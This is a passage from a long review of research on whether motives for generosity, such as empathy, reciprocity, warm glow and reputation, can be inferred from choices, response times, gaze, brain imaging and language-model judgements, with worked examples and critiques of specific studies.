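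The model's weights also have to change with the situation. Wu and colleagues used the laboratory weights to simulate two published experiments. In both, victims punished more than bystanders did, and in one, bystanders punished a thief more readily than they compensated his victim. To reproduce these results, the researchers set w to zero for victims, and for everyone in the experiment with the thief. If w were a fixed trait, the weights from one experiment would have been enough. People plausibly care less about a thief's welfare, but the researchers added that assumption when they already knew the results.

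Because the participants were anonymous and met nobody twice, Wu and colleagues left reputation, deterrence and reciprocity out of the formula.

### Helping a player, or not destroying her points

Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, used a simpler choice. Across four experiments, their 575 participants made choices, judged other people's choices, or did both. Two players first earned between 2 and 10 points each by estimating lengths of time. The researchers then offered one of them, Player A, a bonus of 2, 4 or 6 points.

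In the destroying task, taking the bonus wiped out Player B's points. In the helping task, a lottery had already wiped them out, and Player A could restore them by giving up the bonus. In both tasks, B got nothing if A took the bonus, and both players kept what they had earned if A refused it. Each point in the trials that counted was worth one Swiss franc.

In the experiment that used both tasks, people refused the bonus 33 percent of the time. They failed to help 2.5 percentage points more often than they destroyed, so whether the harm was active or passive made little difference to what they did.

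Lugrin and colleagues modelled how attractive it is to refuse the bonus. Leaving out a number that lets the bonus count for less in the destroying task, their formula is:

score for refusing = bias + g × m × (the lower of A's and B's points) + g × (1 − m) × (B's points − bonus) − (1 − g) × bonus

The bias is a general leaning towards or against refusing, whatever is at stake. The number g measures how much A cares about both players' outcomes rather than only her own. The number m divides that concern between two goals. At m = 0, A wants the largest total, and at m = 1 she wants the worst-off player to have as much as possible.

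Suppose A has 8 points, B has 3 and the bonus is 4, and A has g = 0.8 and no bias. With m = 0, her score for refusing is −1.6, so she probably takes the bonus, since B's 3 points are fewer than the 4 she would give up. With m = 1, the score is +1.6, so she probably refuses it, leaving B with the 3 points. If B had 10 points, A would probably refuse in either case. So only situations in which B has little to lose separate the two goals.

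The researchers compared several formulas by how well each should predict choices left out of the fitting, and this one did best. Its numbers recovered well from simulated data and were not correlated with one another. Lugrin and colleagues then grouped people by their fitted numbers and found four types:

| Type | Share | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally selfish | 20% | Takes the bonus whatever the stakes |
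| Cost-sensitive | 25% | Refuses a small bonus, but less often as it grows |
| Efficiency-sensitive | 39% | Refuses when B would lose more than the bonus |
| Harm-sensitive | 16% | Takes the bonus only when B would lose little |

### Other names for the same types

The "efficiency-sensitive" group can include people who act out of care for B, although its name suggests an interest in total points. When m is 0 and there is no bias, the formula reduces to g × B's points − bonus, so g is the same as the altruism weight λ. A woman who values each of B's points at 0.8 of her own because she cares about B will therefore be placed in this group.

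The cost-sensitive type has a strong bias towards refusing and a low g. At the extreme, where g is 0 and the bias is worth 5 points, A refuses a bonus of 2 or 4 and takes a bonus of 6, however many points B stands to lose. Someone would behave this way if refusing gave her a warm glow worth 5 points, but also if she had a rule against taking things from people and broke it when the bonus was large enough.

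The name "harm-sensitive" is the most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a feeling. The term behind it is the lower of the two players' points, not the harm to B. Suppose B has 10 points, the bonus is 4, g = 0.8 and m = 1. A's score for refusing is 5.6 if she has 8 points but only 0.8 if she has 2, although B would lose 10 points in both cases. The formula describes concern for whoever is worse off, including A herself. Someone could choose this way out of compassion, or because she thinks nobody should leave with nothing.

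Lugrin and colleagues found that the bias and g were related to questionnaire measures of traits such as empathic concern, and that unconditionally selfish people reported less empathic concern than everyone else. They reported no such link for m, the number that distinguishes harm-sensitive from efficiency-sensitive people. The questionnaire results therefore support a division between people who take the bonus regardless and people who don't, but not the finer labels.

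The study also deliberately removed reputation and repayment. The researchers paired players at random and anonymously, and B could neither reward nor punish. This suits Lugrin and colleagues' aim of studying private motives, but it limits what the types mean outside the laboratory. A man who gives generously only when his neighbours can see him would have no reason to refuse the bonus here, and the model would classify him as unconditionally selfish.

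### When people see what others do

In the fourth experiment, Lugrin and colleagues tested how each type responded to changed circumstances. They had 358 people choose, guess how earlier participants had behaved, learn the answers, and then choose again. Some saw a group of earlier participants picked for being selfish.

After harm-sensitive people saw others make selfish choices, their rate of refusing the bonus fell by 19.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 9.3 points among the other types. B still stood to lose the same amount, so if these people had cared only about B, learning that strangers had treated other strangers selfishly should have made no difference. They were the most generous at the start, so they had the furthest to fall, and some of the drop could be a return to their normal level. But they showed no reliable change after any of the other three treatments,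 which makes that explanation less likely. Their restraint seems to have depended partly on believing that others would show it too.

The types themselves were fairly durable. Across all the treatments, 73 percent of people were still in the same group afterwards.

In one of the experiments, 72 people made choices and also rated how appropriate most people would find each choice. They largely agreed that taking the bonus was inappropriate but differed widely in whether they took it, and how strictly a person judged had no detectable relation to what they did. In the larger fourth experiment, the two were modestly correlated (−0.36). The ratings also gave more weight to the worst-off player than people's own choices did. An onlooker who labels motives by what people generally approve of would therefore tend to see harm avoidance in people who were comparing totals.

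### Classifying the motive directly

*Analyzing Social Exchange Motives With Theory-Driven Data and Machine Learning* (2024) tests whether a program can predict the motive itself. In its example, a person might return a favour out of loyalty to their own group or out of self-interest. The study compared eight methods in an experimental exchange game. In the first phase, each person focused on a single motive, and the best method was right 86.96, 67.31 and 70.74 percent of the time for three classes of motive. In the second phase, people considered several motives at once, and the best accuracy was 45.57 percent.

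Data for such a task can look like the records from VIAPPL, a computer game built for research on exchange between groups. Two groups of seven play, and in every round each player gives one token to anyone in the game. The records show whether each token stayed in the giver's group, whether it went to a rich or a poor player, and whether it repaid someone who had given to the giver in the previous round.

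Researchers have derived three motives from these records. They measure ties to a group by the tokens a player has received from its members, interest in wealth by how rich her last recipient was, and the motive to reciprocate by whether she repaid a gift in the previous round. An algorithm then groups similar rounds into strategies, and a hidden Markov model predicts the player's next gift. In this model, she moves between unseen strategies, each of which makes certain gifts more likely. The method that won the first phase also combined clustering with a hidden Markov model.

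A motive derived in this way summarises past behaviour. A player who repays a token gets the same reciprocation label whether she is grateful or hopes to receive another. Similarly, Hausladen and colleagues' "cooperative" intention covered everyone inclined to contribute.

The fall in accuracy from 87, 67 and 71 percent to 46 means little until one knows what guessing would have scored. Guessing is right half the time with two equally common answers, and 12.5 percent of the time with eight. If one answer is much more common than the rest, a program can do better by always choosing it. For example, if 70 percent of tokens stayed within the giver's group, a program that always answered "own group" would score 70 percent without learning anything, and accuracies of 67 or 71 percent would be unimpressive.

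The four accuracies alone do not show that mixed motives are harder for a program to classify. If the first phase used three separate yes-or-no questions and the second required all three answers at once, the second had eight possible combinations. A method that kept its earlier accuracy on each question, with unrelated errors, would then get all three right in 0.8696 × 0.6731 × 0.7074 = 41 percent of cases, so a score of 46 percent would be slightly better than before. If the second phase instead had two equally common answers, 46 percent would be worse than tossing a coin. The best method also differed between the phases. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, performed best in the second.

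The paper also reports that strong relationships with members of one's own group reliably predict reciprocation motives. That could help a program anticipate who will return a favour, but it may not show whether they act from empathy or self-interest. A player who repays her closest partners may be fond of them, or she may think they are the most likely to help her again.

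## Do response times, gaze and brain signals reveal what choices hide?

Two players who repay the same token may differ in how quickly they decide, where they look and how their brains respond. If these differences depend on motive, a model given these measurements could distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. The most direct test of this compared people who had watched a partner suffer with people whose partner had done them a favour.

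### One task, two treatments

Grit Hein and colleagues published the test in *Science* in 2016. Their 34 participants first went through a motive induction, which is meant to produce a particular motive. Each participant had a stranger on either side, both secretly working for the experimenters. In the empathy group, 18 people repeatedly watched one stranger receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, 16 people faced shocks themselves, and one stranger gave up money in several trials to spare them. The other stranger did neither and served as the baseline partner. Both groups received the same number of shocks, so pain alone could not distinguish the groups.

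Everyone then did the same task in a brain scanner. In each trial, they chose between a division of money that was better for themselves and one that was better for their partner. Both treatments made people more generous than they were towards the baseline partner, by about the same amount. A Bayesian comparison gave an 84 percent probability that the two increases were equal. So you couldn't tell which treatment a person had received by counting their extra generous choices.

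Hein and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of activity in each part of the brain. When they compared generous choices in the two groups, they found no region more active in one than in the other, even with a very lenient statistical threshold. But three regions were more active when people gave to either treated partner than when they gave to the baseline partner: the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which often respond when people see someone in pain, and the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards.

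The team then estimated how strongly activity in each region affected the others. They used a dynamic causal model, a set of equations for how activity changes from moment to moment. In simplified form, the equation for the insula is:

change in insula activity = c × cingulate activity + outside input − decay × insula activity

Activity in the cingulate cortex raises activity in the insula if c is positive and lowers it if c is negative. A program adjusts such numbers until the equations reproduce the recorded signals as closely as possible. The full model had seven of these numbers, four for connections between regions and three for outside inputs. For each person, the researchers subtracted each number's value for gifts to the baseline partner from its value for gifts to the treated partner.

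Those seven differences went into a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of points. It learned from the other participants' data and then had to say which treatment the remaining person had received. Hein and colleagues also gave the classifier other inputs for comparison:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | P |
|---|---|---|
| Change in all seven connectivity numbers | 68.4% | 0.016 |
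| Change in the three most useful connections | 77% | 0.0007 |
| Change in activity in the three regions | 55.2% | 0.3 |
| Change in how often the person gave | 41% | 0.93 |
| Change in how often she gave, plus her baseline giving | 64.2% | 0.051 |
| Change in connectivity, plus her baseline connectivity | 83% | 0.00004 |

P is roughly the chance of doing this well by guessing. The most useful connection, from the insula to the ventral striatum, was clearly positive in the reciprocity group and slightly negative in the empathy group.

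### How much the 34 participants can show

The last two rows, which come from a footnote, weaken the claim that only the brain data could reveal the treatment. With 34 people, 68.4 percent is about 23 correct classifications and 64.2 percent is about 22. A researcher who knew how much people gave at baseline, and how much that changed, could therefore nearly match the accuracy of the main connectivity result without a scanner.

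Another finding from the study explains why baseline giving helps. Hein and colleagues split the participants into a more selfish and a more generous half by how they had treated the baseline partner. Watching a partner in pain increased giving only among the selfish half, and receiving a favour increased it only among the generous half. Someone who gave little at baseline and much more afterwards had therefore probably been in the empathy group. The pattern needs confirming, because each of the four resulting groups had only seven to nine people, but it shows that looking only at the average increase misses useful information.

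Hein and colleagues reply that baseline data also helped the brain-connectivity classifier, raising its accuracy to 83 percent. It then classified about six more people correctly than the choice classifier did. That is a fair point, but the comparison still favours the connectivity classifier, because it used several times as many numbers per person as the choice classifier, which used two. The cost of giving also varied from trial to trial, but the choice classifier used only how often people gave, not which costs they accepted.

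The 77 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers ranked the seven numbers by how much each had contributed to the classification, added them one at a time, and found that accuracy peaked at three. The highest of several results tends to be high partly by chance. The 68.4 percent figure avoids this problem, but in a sample this small the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the low 50s to the mid-80s. The choice of brain regions is less of a worry, because the researchers selected regions that responded to both treatments, which did not favour finding a difference between them.

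The classifier's correct answer for each person was the treatment they received, and the treatments differed in more than the motive. People in the reciprocity group liked their helpful partner more than the baseline partner, and those who liked the partner more had a stronger connection from the insula to the striatum (a correlation of 0.59). The classifier may therefore have detected liking for the partner, which Cox's trust games could not separate from reciprocity either.

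The "empathy" label has a similar problem. People who felt worse when they saw the partner in pain later gave more, and Hein and colleagues took this as a sign that the treatment had worked. But the feeling could be empathic concern, personal distress or both, and the experiment didn't offer the kind of easy escape that Batson used to tell the two apart in his work with Elaine.

The main limitation of Hein and colleagues' study is that it compared empathy with reciprocity, not with self-interest. Its classifier had only those two labels, so it would have classified a man who gave only to impress the experimenter as empathic or reciprocal. It also used one set of connection strengths per person, estimated from all of that person's generous choices, so it could not identify the motive for any particular gift.

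### What the time to decide adds

Response times are much cheaper to record than brain scans. To use them, researchers often fit a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of evidence for one option over another. Suppose a woman can give money to a stranger or keep it. Her evidence moves up when she leans towards giving and down when she leans towards keeping, and she decides when it reaches an upper or a lower boundary. Over each short interval:

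new evidence = old evidence + v × length of interval + random noise

v = w(self) × own gain from giving + w(other) × stranger's gain from giving

Her own gain from giving is usually negative because giving costs her money. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds, and the two weights set how much each person's money contributes to it. Dividing the weight on the stranger's money by the weight on her own gives the altruism weight λ. If giving costs her 1 dollar and the stranger gains 3, with a weight of 1 on her money and 0.5 on the stranger's, then v = (1 × −1) + (0.5 × 3) = 0.5.

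*Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* uses a version of the model that adds a third weight, for fairness, and moves the boundaries closer together as time runs out. It fits nearly the same model to food choices, with weights for taste and health instead of money and fairness.

The times matter because very different decision processes can lead to the same choices. These three women all give 73 percent of the time:

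| | Clear preference | Weak preference, more care | No preference, head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift rate, v | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Distance from the midpoint to each boundary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Starting point (midpoint = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Average time for a gift | 0.92 s | 3.70 s | 0.62 s |
| Average time for a refusal | 0.92 s | 3.70 s | 1.24 s |

The times assume noise with a standard deviation of 1 over one second, and leave out the time taken to read the screen and press a button. The second woman's preference is half as strong as the first's, but she waits for twice as much evidence before deciding. The third leans towards giving before considering the amounts, so she gives quickly and refuses slowly.

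In the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in value. The drift-diffusion model predicts choices by the same formula for a person who starts at the midpoint, with v as the difference and twice the boundary distance as β. Using response times along with choices makes it possible to estimate v and the boundary distance separately.

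The model also allows for generous acts without a generous preference. If v is −0.5, a woman's weights favour keeping the money, but with a boundary distance of 1, noise still leads her to give 27 percent of the time. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel made this point when they applied the model to altruistic choices in 2015. Some gifts may be mistakes with no motive behind them.

None of this identifies a motive. The altruist, the warm-glow giver and the reputation seeker who each gave 2 dollars had formulas that gave the same result for every amount. If evidence builds according to those formulas, all three will also take equally long to decide. A head start could likewise come from care for the stranger, a habit of saying yes or a wish to look kind. The drift-diffusion model isn't specific to social choices either. According to *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct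 brain activation*, the same version fits both moral choices and judgements about what people see.

### Why a fast gift need not be a heartfelt one

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that a fast choice may reflect a strong preference between the options rather than a natural impulse. Some researchers had inferred that if people give faster than they keep, generosity must be the natural impulse and selfishness the result of calculation. After accounting for strength of preference in two datasets, Krajbich and colleagues found no evidence that one type of choice was systematically faster than the other.

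The woman with weights of 1 and 0.5 shows how an experimenter could get either result. Keep her boundaries at a distance of 1 and give her two different experiments:

| | Cost to her | Stranger's gain | v | How often she gives | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 1 | 6 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 27% | 0.92 s |
| Experiment B | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2% | 0.48 s |

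In experiment A, she takes 0.58 seconds on average to give and 0.91 seconds to refuse, so she seems spontaneously kind. Experiment B changes only the amounts on offer, but the two times swap and she seems spontaneously selfish.

A choice that is easy for one person can be hard for another. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a study by Merkel and Lohse that found no evidence that fairness is intuitive after accounting for how difficult each person found the choice. The review advises against drawing firm conclusions yet about social preferences and speed. It adds that a "fast" response may only be faster than others, and still slow enough for careful thought.

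Setting a deadline is a better test than recording response times, because the experimenter controls the deadline. *Decoding fairness motivations from multivariate brain activity patterns* (Speer and Boksem, 2020) cites two meta-analyses in which people cooperated more when they had less time or less mental control. One explanation, from the drift-diffusion model, is that people under time pressure decide on less evidence, so a head start affects their choice more. If a deadline moved the third woman's boundaries from 1 to 0.6, she would give 88 percent of the time instead of 73. The experimenter would learn that giving is her default, but not the reason for it.

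### Two motives at once

Response times could still help if empathy and reciprocity produced different parameter values in the model. Saulin, Horn and colleagues, including Hein, examined this in *The neural computation of human prosocial choices in complex motivational states* (2022), using treatments much like those in the 2016 study. Each woman interacted with four partners. One received shocks, one gave up money to spare her from shocks, one did both and one did neither.

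Women chose the generous option 67.7 percent of the time with the baseline partner, 77.0 percent after the empathy treatment, 73.1 percent after the reciprocity treatment and 77.4 percent after both. They decided faster with all three treated partners than with the baseline partner, but response times did not differ reliably among the three. The drift rate did not differ reliably between the combined treatment and either single treatment.

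After both treatments, the women's starting point was about 6 percent closer to the generous option than after reciprocity alone. The difference from empathy alone was smaller and statistically uncertain. Activity in the dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions, rose most in the women whose starting point moved most.

A shift in the starting point shows how the women came to give more often, but it is hard to treat as a marker of motive because it was clear only where the amount of giving also differed. Unlike in the 2016 study, women gave more often after the empathy treatment than after the reciprocity treatment, so their choices alone gave some indication of which treatment they had received. Saulin and colleagues did not test whether the earlier connectivity pattern recurred.

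Their sample and the low stakes also limit what the results can show about self-interest. They analysed 33 women and excluded five others because of their choices, mainly for being generous fewer than ten times in the whole experiment. A hundred points were worth 50 cents, and only two choices counted for payment. The amount a woman stood to lose had no detectable effect on her choices, but it might if the stakes were higher.

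### Where people look and how their bodies react

Gaze can sometimes rule out a motive. Suppose a screen shows a donor how much her gift would cost her and, in another corner, how much the charity already has. An altruist needs the second figure to decide how much to give, while a warm-glow giver who values only her own gift can ignore it. If an eye tracker shows she never looks at the second figure, her gift can't have depended on it. This resembles the experiments where dictators could click to find out what the recipient would get, except that the donor doesn't have to decide openly whether to find out.

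It is harder to infer a motive from what people look at than from what they don't look at. A donor may study the recipient's amount because she wants him to have more, because she is afraid he will end up ahead of her, or because the number's size and colour catch her eye. Eye movements would distinguish an altruist from a warm-glow giver only if one of them needed information that the other didn't.

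Researchers can also measure attention without an eye tracker. *Selective attention to pain and empathy* (Omyan, Mazidi and Khatibi, 2022) used a dot-probe task to measure how strongly faces in pain drew the attention of 50 blood donors. Half of the donors said they gave for altruistic reasons, while the other half gave for health reasons. In a dot-probe task, two pictures appear briefly and a dot then replaces one of them. People tend to respond faster if they were already attending to that side. The comparison is useful here because all the donors performed the same act, but half did it for their own benefit. However, the labels came partly from the donors' own accounts, and motives were not randomly assigned, so any difference in attention could reflect the kind of person who gives for health reasons rather than the motive itself.

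Heart rate, sweating and pupil size show how aroused a person is, but not why. Someone may sweat because she feels for a victim, because she can't bear to watch, or because her employer is watching her. In Batson's capsule experiment, women interpreted their reaction to Elaine as distress or concern depending on what the experimenters had said about the capsule. They had all watched the same suffering, so it is doubtful that a skin sensor would have distinguished the groups.

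### From an active region to a mental state

Inferring a mental state from brain activity has the same weakness as inferring it from speed. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised this step, known as reverse inference. *When fixing problems kills personal development* illustrates his objection with the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the three regions in Hein and colleagues' model. Early work showed that this region is active when possible responses conflict, and many researchers then took its activity as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that effort activates it too, even without conflict.

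How much such a signal reveals depends on how often it occurs for other reasons. Suppose the insula responds strongly in 80 percent of gifts made out of empathic concern and in 50 percent of other gifts. If half of all gifts come from concern, a strong response raises the probability of concern from 50 to 62 percent. If only one gift in ten comes from concern, the same response raises the probability from 10 to 15 percent. Reverse inference therefore provides some evidence of motive, but weak evidence. Testing a classifier on new people shows how weak, though only for the alternatives that the experiment included.

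A response in the ventral striatum when someone donates could reflect pleasure at the charity's gain, warm glow or the prospect of a good reputation. Weiß and colleagues describe an experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues in which this region responded when participants received money and when a tax-like transfer sent money to a charity. It responded more strongly to voluntary donations than to the tax-like transfers. In an experiment by Izuma and colleagues, it was more active when people donated in front of others than when they donated unobserved.

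Harbaugh's comparison is more informative than the brain region involved, because it resembles the tax that separated the altruist from the warm-glow giver. A response to the compulsory transfer suggests that a person values the charity's gain. The extra response to a voluntary gift fits warm glow, though people may also enjoy having a choice. Still, taking pleasure in a charity's gain may not lead people to give. In *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, people with more empathic concern had stronger striatal responses when a charity gained money (a correlation of 0.44), but the responses had no detectable relation to how much people donated.

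### Decoding selfish and prosocial players

Speer and Boksem set out to decode selfish and prosocial motives in 31 people, who divided 20 euros with a series of opponents. Some rounds were a dictator game and others an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. Someone who wants only money should offer a lot when the recipient can refuse and little otherwise. The researchers called people selfish if their offers differed a lot between the games, and prosocial if they were generous in both.

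The classifier used brain activity to predict which *game* a person was playing. It was more accurate for people whose offers differed more between the two games, with a correlation of 0.48 in brain areas associated with self-control and 0.37 in areas associated with thinking about other minds. Speer and Boksem suggest that prosocial players considered the recipient's welfare in both games, while selfish players thought about the recipient only when he could punish them.

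A simpler explanation is that the classifier detected different offers. Any brain activity connected with the size of the offer would help it with a player who gives 10 euros in one game and 2 in the other, but not with one who gives 10 in both. The players' choices had already separated them into the labelled groups. The "prosocial" label also covers anyone who was generous without a threat, including people who enjoyed giving or wanted the researchers to think well of them.

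According to the paper, the results also fit the opposite account, in which prosocial players restrained a selfish impulse in both games and selfish players did so in only one. A summary from Rotterdam School of Management (2020), where both researchers worked, omits this reservation and says that prosocial participants seem to empathise intuitively.

Other studies have mostly tried to explain how much people give. *Decoding the Charitable Brain* (Era, Fusaro and Gallo, 2017) describes a study by Tusche and colleagues (2016) of the separate contributions of empathy and perspective taking to charitable giving. The study separates two sources of generosity, which is more than most attempt, but perspective taking is a skill that can serve any goal. In *Electrophysiological Markers of Fairness and Selfishness*, Miraghaie, Pouretemad and colleagues (2022) also sorted their 39 players by behaviour,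 and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. An early brain response came 10 milliseconds sooner in the selfish players than in the fair ones.

More recent work has the same focus. *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism* (2023) traces differences in how people divide money to early brain processing of how unequal the amounts are. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026), researchers made people more generous by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the targeted brain rhythms affect giving. But the models they fitted weigh one's own interest against the other person's, and a higher weight on the other person, λ, doesn't show why someone gives more.

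### A bonus on top of empathy

Combining many studies does not remove this difficulty if they all share it. Weiß and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn of 36 brain-imaging studies with 1,150 participants. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active when people gave with no prospect of an outside reward than when giving could pay off. But the "altruistic" category included giving to feel good about following a norm, which is self-interested if motives are defined by their ultimate goals. The two kinds of giving were also mostly studied in different games, so the brain differences may reflect what the games required. For this reason, Weiß and colleagues call the evidence for separate networks "not yet conclusive".

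Iotzov and colleagues came closest to comparing empathy with self-interest, and they avoided this problem by using a single task. Participants watched a partner in pain and then divided points with her. In one of the two conditions, they would also earn a bonus if they chose generously in most trials. The bonus made people more generous, and a higher drift rate in a drift-diffusion model accounted for the increase. The bonus had the largest effect on the insula in people with low empathy and little effect in people with high empathy.

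Weiß and colleagues reanalysed data from 31 of these participants. The cingulate cortex and the insula were more active during generous choices without the bonus, and an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet was more active during generous choices with it. The researchers used a lenient statistical threshold, so the locations are tentative. People in the bonus condition also had to keep track of whether they had been generous often enough, which could itself change brain activity. The bonus added self-interest to empathy, so no group gave for the money alone.

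The same design could test whether brain signals provide information that choices don't. A researcher could scan people while the bonus is on offer, use the signals to predict who is giving for the money, and then withdraw the bonus without warning. Only those who cared about the partner should keep giving. She would then have to compare her predictions with ones based only on how much each person gave before learning of the bonus, since that is easy to record and proved informative in Hein and colleagues' data.

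## Can language models infer the motive from a description?

A charity's log doesn't normally include the donor's reasons, but a person who tells a friend about the gift usually says something about why it happened. They might state a motive ("She couldn't bear to think of him without a kitchen") or hint at one ("She was about to ask him for a loan"). Language models train on vast amounts of such writing, and to predict the next word well, a model has to learn which reasons people usually give for which acts. Centaur learned from participants' choices in experiments, whereas an ordinary language model learns mostly from what people write about one another, so what it learns about motives is largely how people talk about them.

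Stories often include circumstances that choice records lack, such as who was watching or who owed whom a favour. But storytellers choose what to mention. Suppose that a fifth of donors give for the sake of their reputation, and that half of all gifts have an audience, whatever the motive. In a log that records every audience, the presence of one is then no evidence of motive. If storytellers mention onlookers in 60 percent of their stories about reputation seekers and in 10 percent of the others, a mention of onlookers raises the probability of a reputation motive from 20 to 60 percent. A model that has learned this pattern will do well with stories, but it will overestimate the probability of a reputation motive when a researcher's form records that an audience was present.

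How hard it is to infer the motive depends on the description. If the description states the motive, the model only has to read it. If it gives a hint, the model has to connect the hint to the act. If it does neither, the model, like a human reader, can only rely on what people tend to assume about such acts.

### Questions with an agreed answer

Most tests of motive reasoning use descriptions with hints. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 multiple-choice questions about 200 situations. Some questions give a person's behaviour and ask for the motive, some give the motive and ask for the behaviour, and some ask for both. Language models drafted the questions from invented character profiles, Amazon reviews and blog posts, and the researchers revised them by hand. Five annotators then answered each question, and the researchers corrected those with conflicting answers.

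The best of 29 models, GPT-4o, answered 80.89 percent of the questions correctly. That version dates from May 2024, so its score doesn't measure what current models can do. Averaged over ten of the stronger models, accuracy was 79 percent on questions about physical needs and 68 percent on those about love and belonging. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy for most of them, and GPT-4o's fell to 76.33 percent.

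In one question, a country singer who is close to her community has been visiting barbecue restaurants across Texas and learning from the cooks, and the model has to predict what she will do next and why. The correct answer is that she writes a ballad about it to deepen her connection with the community. GPT-4o chose a fundraising concert, motivated by commitment to local causes, which Yong and colleagues call overly idealistic. That may be right, but the singer is fictional, and the ballad is correct only because most people would pick it. The test therefore measures agreement with readers. The researchers chose questions with a clear consensus, so they left out many of the cases in which readers would disagree about a motive.

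Its categories also don't separate empathy from self-interest. A man who phones his sister because he is lonely and one who phones her because she is ill could both fall under love and belonging.

Other tests, from research on theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), deal with helping directly. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) contains 225 interactions between two agents, with questions about what each believes, whether one is trying to help or hinder the other, and what one thinks the other wants. The answers to the questions about goals depend on what the agents believe. For example, if Jessica sends someone to the wrong cupboard when she knows where the plates are, she is hindering him, but if she doesn't know, she may be trying to help. *MuMA-ToM* therefore has the model assume that she knows. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a test for robots, MindPower, with 590 examples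 that combine video and text. A robot's program has to correct a person's false belief, or infer what the person is trying to do and finish it.

A model could score perfectly on both tests without being able to tell empathy from self-interest, because "helping" is the answer in one test and the premise of the other. Someone may fetch the right plates because they are fond of the other person or because they want dinner.

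### A doctor who reports a colleague

A description with no obvious hint about motive shows more clearly what a model assumes. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used such a story from an earlier experiment by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. The story gives no reason for what Dr Bauer does.

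Readers rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements concerned duty, three a wish to help others, three self-interest and three hostility, such as wanting to humiliate others. Readers also rated sixteen character traits. Brotzeller's team had collected ratings from 125 people who read a version in which the fraud had recently happened in their own team, and from 742 who read a version in which they had heard about it later. Wu and Dreher gave the same materials to five language models and asked each to answer as a member of the public with a given age, gender and student status. They collected 200 answers per model for each ending and each version of the story.

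The table shows how much the average rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the sample of 125.

| | Wish to help others | Duty | Self-interest | Hostility | Moral character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | −0.01 | +2.55 | −0.80 | +0.66 | +1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −1.06 | −0.20 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | +3.62 | −0.73 | −0.15 | +2.27 |
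| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +4.95 | −2.76 | +0.49 | +2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.62 | −0.31 | +0.26 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | +3.93 | −3.07 | −0.38 | +2.61 |

Humans and models both rated a doctor who reports fraud as having a better character and a stronger sense of duty than one who doesn't. Reporting also raised every model's rating of his wish to help, but it didn't change the human rating. Across all the endings, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than humans did, self-interest 0.91 points lower and hostility 1.07 points lower.

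The human figure of −0.01 is an average, and the ratings behind it vary. People rated the wish to help at 3.24 for silence, 3.38 for a report to the compliance department, 3.53 for one to the authorities and 2.80 for one to the newspaper. The rating for silence is surprisingly high, I suspect because the statements mention "others" without specifying which others. A doctor who keeps quiet may be helping Dr Schmitt. In another of Brotzeller's experiments, about an insurance company, people explained in their own words why an employee had kept quiet about colleagues' misconduct, and 53 percent of the answers mentioned concern for others. So part of the disagreement may be about whom Dr Bauer would be helping, with the models' ratings mostly reflecting help for patients and the public.

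A researcher who compared only the character ratings would have missed all this. For each model, Wu and Dreher correlated the average character ratings for the four endings with the human averages. In the version that the 125 people read, the correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, but a correlation over four points is weak evidence. Llama's was 0.92 even though it rated silence and a newspaper report almost the same (4.09 and 4.08), while humans gave them 2.70 and 3.38.

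The models' ratings of motive and character were also related differently from people's. With the other motives held fixed, people rated Dr Bauer's character about 0.14 points lower for each extra point of hostility they saw in him. In most of the models, the corresponding change was between −0.07 and +0.01. Wu and Dreher warn that this comparison is delicate because the models' ratings bunched near the ends of the scale. Gemini, for example, rated every duty statement 6 whenever Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the compliance department or the authorities, so its duty ratings in those cases could not correlate with any other rating.

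Two hundred answers from one model are also not like answers from 200 people. Making the imagined reader about 16 years older changed the models' motive ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10.

### Reading the motive inside the model

A model may give a story a low hostility rating because it detects little hostility, or it may detect some and still give a low rating because developers train chatbots to be polite about people. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to find out which by examining the internal activity of Gemma 4 12B, which anyone can record because the model is open.

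As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results to get a single score. To fit the weights, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the upstairs tenant keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Every version mentions that the dog is alone all day, that the tenant has a larger flat and that Tom and the tenant have argued about noise. Only the last sentence differs:

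- Tom believes people should respect rules (duty).
- He is worried about the dog (concern for others).
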